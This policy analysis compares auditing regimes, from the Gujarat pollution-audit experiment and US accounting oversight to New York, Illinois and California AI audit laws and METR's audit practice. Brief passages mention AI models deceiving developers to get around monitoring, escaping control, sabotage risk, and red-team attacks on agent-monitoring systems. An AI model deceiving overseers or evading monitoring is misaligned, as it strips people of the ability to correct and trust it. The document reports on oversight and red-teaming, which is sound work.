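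Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in the second year audited factories under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

An authority could check AI audits for the same pattern without redoing any of them. If the highest permitted error rate were 5% and most audits reported a rate between 4% and 5%, the authority would have good reason to investigate.

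### Why auditors misreported

An auditor whom the client can dismiss may lose future work by reporting a violation. Let V be the value of that work and d the chance that an honest report will lose it. Inventing the readings also saves the cost of measuring, s. Against this, the auditor faces a chance q of being caught and a loss L if that happens. Misreporting pays if

s + dV > qL.

Under the old rules, d was high and q was close to zero. Random assignment brought d close to zero by removing most of the auditor's reason to please the factory. The re-checks raised q. The higher fee raised L, because an auditor who was struck off would lose better-paid work. A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still not measured anything.

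Re-checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If an auditor invents the results of ten audits and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

Some evidence suggests the same conflict exists in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

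### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper's separate estimates give much weaker support for the claim about air.

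The size of the effect also depends on a few factories that polluted extremely heavily under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57% to 60%. The factories that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, probably because the board punished only large violations severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

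Similarly, if an AI authority withdrew certificates only after disasters, suppliers would have little reason to fix the moderate faults that honest auditors reported.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They caution that their cost estimate is incomplete and that the value they put on cleaner air and water may be wrong for Gujarat.

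### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules was subject to all of them. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not have tested each change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, even if a central pool paid the fee, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor unless auditors were assigned at random.

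There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise under the old ones. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-rule factories after the colleges had recently re-checked their work. But the researchers did not randomize either change, so other causes are possible. The effect of randomly assigning auditors to factories, without the other changes, remains unknown.

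### What India adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit system, did not agree until 2015. The board then began assigning auditors at random, using software, and setting their fees in advance. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors would also "have their work double-checked for accuracy".

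According to 3ie, the board had not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019, and its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". Reading a report can reveal missing pages or suspicious clusters of numbers, but it can't distinguish a plausible invented number from a real one. The 80% reduction in false reports is therefore not good evidence for the system Gujarat adopted.

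Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but did not adopt it. Neither had a system of outside auditors, and in 2019 their factories still certified their own compliance once a year. An AI authority in a country with few auditors would face the same difficulty.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules also bar auditors from examining their own work or companies in which they have a financial interest. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

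The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, and one clause allows auditors to accept work directly from a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Auditors have the right to enter a site and take samples only in audits that a government body assigns. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will also need pooled fees and repeat audits.

If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, objects that this leaves the audits with no real authority, and criticises the rules for not requiring publication of the reports. Letting officials overrule auditors makes sense if the officials have repeated the measurement, as the colleges did in the experiment, but is much harder to justify if they have only read the same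 documents.

### Five ways to pay for an audit

The Gujarat experiment tested one alternative to auditee-pays. Other industries separate the auditor from the client in different ways.

| Source of the money | Who chooses the auditor | Incentive for the auditor | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | Keep the client | EU product certification |
| A levy on the industry | A public body, which uses its own staff | Find faults, since no single company can withhold the fee | Inspection of US company auditors |
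| Taxes | A government agency | Satisfy the agency, with no client to lose | US meat inspection |
| An insurer | The insurer | Prevent losses that the insurer would have to cover | Steam boiler inspection |
| A fee pool | A regulator or another central body | Do acceptable work at lowest cost, unless someone re-checks it | English local councils |

Inspectors paid from taxes are independent of the companies they inspect, but governments often employ too few of them. Gujarat's board was responsible for about 20,000 factories, and the High Court had introduced outside audits partly because the board's own inspections were failing.

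Insurers have a direct interest in accurate inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since 1866, and it loses money if it overlooks a dangerous one. However, an insurer has less reason to look for harm that its policy does not cover. It also needs data on past losses to set a price, and there is none for a new AI system. Boilers usually fail one at a time, but a single fault in an AI model could cause claims from every customer at once.

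A central body has appointed auditors for English councils since 1983. Most councils now pay their audit fees to Public Sector Audit Appointments, a company that hires audit firms and assigns them to councils. This prevents councils from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it has not guaranteed timely audits. An official review in 2020 found that fees were at least 25% too low for the work required. Only five of 467 audits for the 2022–23 financial year were finished by the deadline. Low fees were only one of several causes of the delays, but a central body that sets fees has to set them high enough to cover the work.

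### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The best-known failure of having companies pay their own auditors involved Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account, so Enron got rid of an auditor who disagreed with it without having to dismiss the firm.

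Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire them, and auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted companies to switch audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

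The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. A levy on listed companies and securities brokers provides most of its budget, and the SEC appoints its members. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, but they do not usually repeat the audit.

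The inspectors still find many faults. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, they judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These rates overstate the problem across all audits, because the inspectors concentrate on risky ones. A fault in the working papers also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong.

Studies that compare inspected and uninspected auditors are more informative. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors worked in countries that did not let the board inspect them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests they trusted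 the figures more. Both studies measure audit quality indirectly, but they reasonably support the view that inspection helps even when the client still pays the auditor.

Inspectors can also be compromised. The audit firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and then revised the working papers for some of them. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the re-checks in Gujarat might also begin to collude with auditors after the two-year experiment.

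### Could re-checks work for AI?

The Gujarat re-checks were simple because a second person could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare the result with a fixed limit. Some AI audits are nearly as easy to repeat. A second auditor can run the same version of an AI that reads X-rays on the same images and compare its answers with later biopsy results.

Even then, chance can make two honest results differ. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 random decisions and finds 3% wrong. If a re-checker draws another 1,000, the standard deviation of the difference between their results is

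√(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.76 percentage points.

In 95% of cases, two honest results would therefore differ by no more than 1.5 points. A re-check that found 4% of decisions wrong would not be evidence against the auditor, but a finding of 5% would need explaining. Re-checking the same 1,000 decisions removes this source of variation, as long as the auditor did not pick the easy ones.

Before it could use re-checks to punish or reward auditors, an AI authority would have to standardise several things:

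- **The system.** The auditor and the re-checker need the identical version, including its settings and connected databases.
- **The sample.** The authority should draw the cases at random from the complete log, after the decisions have been made, so that nobody can prepare for them.
- **The definition of a failure.** As with sepsis, different definitions can give very different counts for the same patients.
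- **The correct answer.** Someone has to specify which evidence settles a case and who decides when experts disagree.
- **The limit.** The authority has to set a maximum failure rate and a margin for honest disagreement.

Re-checking a language model also requires a rule about repeated runs, because the same request can produce different answers. Agents are even harder to re-check, because a second run may turn into a different task.

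Other parts of an AI audit are matters of judgement. Two honest, competent auditors might disagree about whether nurses could realistically overrule a triage system on a busy night. Paying auditors to agree with a re-checker would then encourage them to guess the re-checker's answer. The PCAOB's method suits such questions better than Gujarat's, because an inspector can ask whether the auditor watched a night shift, interviewed the nurses and recorded the evidence against the conclusion.

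That requires records made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records and without truly independent verification. According to J-PAL, Gujarat has gone further with pollution by installing devices that send live readings from factories. Sending AI logs straight to an outside custodian would have the same advantage.

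The flat fee would also need to change. About 90% of the Gujarat factories that filed reports made textiles, so the cost of an audit varied fairly little. A fee suited to an AI that reads X-rays would be far too low for an agent that helps run a power grid, and the auditor would have to do less thorough work or lose money. The authority could set fees by type of system and revise them based on the hours auditors spend.

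Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. If only two bodies could assess grid software, a supplier could often guess which one would be assigned and could offer either of them other work. Each new auditor would also need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of effort. If assignments lasted three years and the supplier could neither end nor renew them, new auditors would have to learn the system less often, and they would not need to please the supplier to keep the work.

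## Laws that require AI audits: New York City, Illinois and California

New York City has required independent audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. Under both laws, the organisation being audited chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. California passed two laws in 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

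### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers to use a hiring tool for jobs in the city only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", who tests whether the tool puts people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity at a disadvantage. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

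The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rough threshold known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The four-fifths rule is crude for small groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool is equally likely to select men and women and advances half of all applicants. Chance alone would put one group's ratio below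 0.8 about 11% of the time.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other will score above the median, so the audit will report a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, about 11.7% of the first group and 8.2% of the second will get interviews, a ratio of 0.70.

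### Who may audit a hiring tool

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment". According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023), the rule disqualifies anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for an employer that uses it, or who has a significant financial interest in such an employer.

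The audit fee does not count as such an interest, so an auditor who displeases an employer can still lose next year's work. The auditor also depends on the tool's vendor. Most employers rent their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's system or training data. A hospital that hired an auditor for its triage software would face the same obstacle unless the law or its contract with the supplier guaranteed access.

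### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers in other kinds of work.

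The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, uses no AI or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they surveyed employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

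A service-record rule could fail in the same way if suppliers decided whether their software was critical. An authority could require each hospital to register all its AI systems, including those it considers exempt, and to give a reason for each exemption, which the authority could then check.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

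Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could serve as evidence. Even if the auditor is honest, unlike the auditors in Gujarat who invented compliant readings, a New York employer can keep a bad result to itself. Requiring auditors to send every report directly to the authority would prevent this.

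### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. In this larger set, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it may seem to, because each audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

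In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, which can greatly affect the impact ratio. Suppose 50 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them all, women would become the most selected group, with a rate of 90/150, or 0.6, and the men's impact ratio would be 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

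Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors are supposed to use data from real hiring, but may use test data if there is too little real data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. An audit based on random scores provides no evidence about how the tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit.

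These documents would make a poor track record. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether year-to-year changes came from new software or different applicants. Some 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 report, and some employers overwrote the previous report by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of all audits, with version numbers and the dates the data cover.

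### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Few applicants would complain anyway, because they seldom know whether software rejected them or whether the law covered that software.

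The department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers published the results. The comptroller did not establish that all 17 were real violations. The review also covered only companies that had published an audit, so it could not have found any that failed to publish a required one.

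The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that waits for complaints and receives very few would have little evidence either way.

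Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Their account of the review largely matches DLA Piper's.

The city still lacks good evidence on whether the audits have reduced discrimination. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other workplace algorithms affect employees, and the study may provide some of that evidence.

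### Which developers Illinois will audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Most of the law's other duties come from earlier laws in California and New York, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

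The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The act requires audits only of developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up below that threshold would not need an audit even if it trained an equally powerful model, and neither would a hospital that bought the model.

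The law takes effect in two stages:

| Date | Duties that begin |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Large developers file a statement with the state. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents, publish a report on each new model and protect whistleblowers. |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year. |

A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. An auditor who starts early in 2028 will also have little to examine, because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty.

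### What the Illinois auditor examines

The auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

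Each developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for and responds to such risks and how it protects its models from theft. The auditor's report must describe any significant departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have enough authority. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest.

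The developer writes the framework. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk, so a company with modest commitments could get a better audit report than one that promised more and missed a target. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditor compared each reading with a legal limit.

A favourable audit report would not certify a product for any sector. The auditor examines how the company manages its models and does not have to measure how often a model makes mistakes in a hospital. If triage software built on an audited company's model delayed treatment for hundreds of patients, one at a time, the harm might never count as catastrophic, because no single incident would be large enough. Most specialised medical software, such as a network that reads X-rays, would fall far below the computing threshold.

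A hospital might still find the report useful. If the auditor found that a developer had released a model without the tests it had promised, the hospital would have good reason to distrust the developer's other assurances. But the hospital would also need its own evidence about how the software performs on its patients.

### Independence, access and fines in Illinois

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. The Act does not require a change of auditor after a set time or a second opinion on the auditor's work.

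The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with frontier safety specialists, but Illinois keeps no list of approved firms. Developers also pay the state's costs of administering the law, in shares set by the responsible agency. Illinois could have paid the auditors from a similar levy, which would have removed developers' control over the auditors' fees.

Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. But to protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict their copying and note-taking. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a stolen model could cause harm. In the United States, however, inspectors of company auditors rely on the auditors' working papers, and an AI auditor who could not take notes might have little to show an inspector.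 The developer could instead keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor saw.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, though the Act allows for the possibility that they may sometimes hold an unredacted one. The developer makes the redactions and must explain each one where possible. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

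Only Illinois's attorney general can sue for the main fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and a smaller share for a larger developer. A bad audit report does not by itself stop the company from selling the model. A large developer must file a statement before operating in Illinois, but the statement mainly identifies its owners, offices and contacts.

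The incident-reporting rules may produce useful evidence sooner than the audits. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody has already suffered harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a significantly higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out this kind of near miss.

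### California and Virginia: checking the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved SB 813. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It sets no date for the first designation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

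The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier that misleads the state, keeps poor records or loses its independence. As in Illinois, the assessed company may pay the verifier, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

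Developers do not have to use a verifier, and the state must declare that it does not endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the state's standards can count as evidence but cannot settle the case. A designated verifier might be a sensible choice for the Illinois audit, since Illinois leaves developers to find competent auditors themselves.

An early draft of SB 813 came much closer to certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks changes to the bill, shows that private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this before passing the bill. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification,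 but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

A companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the legislation, adds in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that unregistered companies and individuals may not offer or conduct AI audits. Registration is therefore a basic requirement, unlike designation under SB 813, which recognises special expertise.

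Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state legislative commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition. The group expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from developers. On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and hire outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent directors is supposed to oversee how each company responds to the findings.

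The accord does not say who is qualified to assess the controls, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, or leave the most serious risks out of the assessment, and still claim to have met the commitment. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assessments, and would probably gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors. But the accord does leave these questions open, and even New York City's short list of ties that disqualify an auditor is more specific.

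In early December 2026, Congress was considering stronger measures, but none had become law. The news site Transformer described three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and these evaluators would not depend on the companies for business.

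If Congress required outside audits, a developer might not need a separate one for Illinois. The state's Act lets companies follow a federal rule instead if that rule's requirements for audits and incident reports are at least roughly equivalent.

### Arguments for and against mandatory audits

Supporters want safeguards in place before a serious accident. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, state senator Mary Edly-Allen says that Illinois should act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organisation, supported both California bills as parts of one system for AI safety and accountability.

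The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. It argues that these firms stake their reputations on each audit, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to apply, whereas an AI auditor may have to decide what counts as an error.

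That lack of rules is industry's main objection. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", according to Citizen Portal. Bennett argued that no objective standards existed for judging auditors and that a register without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". An official register could also make weak auditors look trustworthy.

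New York's experience partly supports Bennett. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can never exceed 1, because each group is compared with the most selected one. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include. If auditors can't calculate a simple ratio consistently, they are unlikely to agree on whether nurses can realistically overrule a triage system.

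But waiting for perfect standards would also have a drawback. Researchers discovered many of these faults only because the city had made employers publish their audits. Under SB 813, the state must write the criteria before it designates any verifiers, which is a reasonable middle course. Illinois has less time, because developers there must start hiring auditors on the same day that California's criteria are due.

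The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) suggests that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff would miss. But it doubts that the methods are ready, warning that tests often fail to measure what assessors want to know and that nobody can easily predict how people will use or misuse a system. Independence alone will not solve either problem, though a year of recorded use would help show how people use the system.

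### Whether any of these laws requires a period of use

None of the city and state laws requires an AI system to have been in use for a minimum time, though each includes a one-year period for another purpose. In New York City, an audit can be no more than a year old. Illinois requires an audit every year. In California, a verifier must wait at least 12 months after its designation before sending the state its first annual report.

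New York City's law comes closest to requiring a record of real-world use, because it allows audits to use test data only when there is too little data from real hiring. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data, according to the National Law Review. But employers can still screen applicants with a new tool that no one has used elsewhere, because its audit can use test data.

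Illinois requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day of release, but the model does not have to pass an audit first. An annual audit might cover a model that has been on sale for eleven months or one released the previous week. Approval under the MONITOR Act would come before release, when no record of public use could exist. To require such a record, Congress would have to allow provisional release to a limited number of users, with full approval later.

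## How AI audits are carried out and paid for today

Auditors have far more freedom in how they examine an AI system than accountants have with a company's books. There is no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Much of what outsiders know about current practice comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

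### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the company first agree on which system and version to audit, which risks to check and which period to cover. A narrow scope saves money, but Desai warns that customers may take limited findings as an endorsement of the whole system. If an auditor checked only a triage tool's data security, that limit should appear prominently on the certificate.

An auditor needs criteria to judge the system against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own safety policies, the law and the industry's best practice. But the company writes its own policies, and laws on AI rarely set a maximum failure rate.

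The auditor then needs access. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has listed what outsiders would need to be able to do to investigate an incident involving an AI agent: run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, even a million documents are useless to an auditor without someone to explain them.

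In return, the auditor has to keep the company's secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. Hackers can also target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that held a year of hospital logs would also need strong security.

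During testing, the auditor tries to make the system or its safeguards fail. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI.

The auditor also reviews records, such as incident logs and minutes of safety decisions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist about the evidence behind its claims. A checklist puts the company's answers on record, so it can't easily change them later. But the answers remain unverified until the auditor checks them against something the company does not control, which TÜV Rheinland did not do with PIP's purchase of silicone.

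The company then reads the draft findings and can correct errors. It can also use this step to press for softer wording, so it helps if readers can see what changed. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its original review of an Anthropic report alongside an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix explaining the differences.

Finally, the auditor can send a full report to the company's board or a regulator and publish a shorter one, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The contract determines whether the company may delete passages or block publication, and METR's contracts have differed on both points.

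### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor had to accept without verifying.

| Level | What the auditor can see and judge | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides, and mainly about one system | Yes, at the best of current practice |
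| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The evidence for an audit can include a model's inner workings, records of its training, the company's use of computing power and interviews with staff. Auditors get more access at higher audit levels. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise it for them.

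Current audits are short compared with a twelve-month trial. METR's attacks on monitoring systems took three weeks each, and its broadest assessment so far, at four companies, covered one month. The two upper levels would require auditors to stay in contact with a company for much longer, because an auditor who visits once cannot know what happens afterward.

Only something like AAL-4 is meant to rule out a fraud like PIP's. An authority that certified AI today would have to accept the risk that a determined supplier might deceive the auditor. Logs and patient outcomes from the hospital itself would reduce that risk, but it is harder for outsiders to check for secrets in a developer's training process.

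Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, so they could gain from more auditing. However, the proposal does not overstate what auditors can offer, since it describes half of its own scale as technically and organisationally out of reach.

### Why findings should lapse

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions it depends on, and to expire automatically when an important condition no longer holds. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and the software around them, and users change how they use both.

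If a supplier makes an important change about once every eight weeks, at irregular times, the chance that an audit finding still applies after t weeks is e^(−t/8). That is 22% after 12 weeks and about 0.2% after a year. An annual audit would therefore describe the current system for only a small part of the year.

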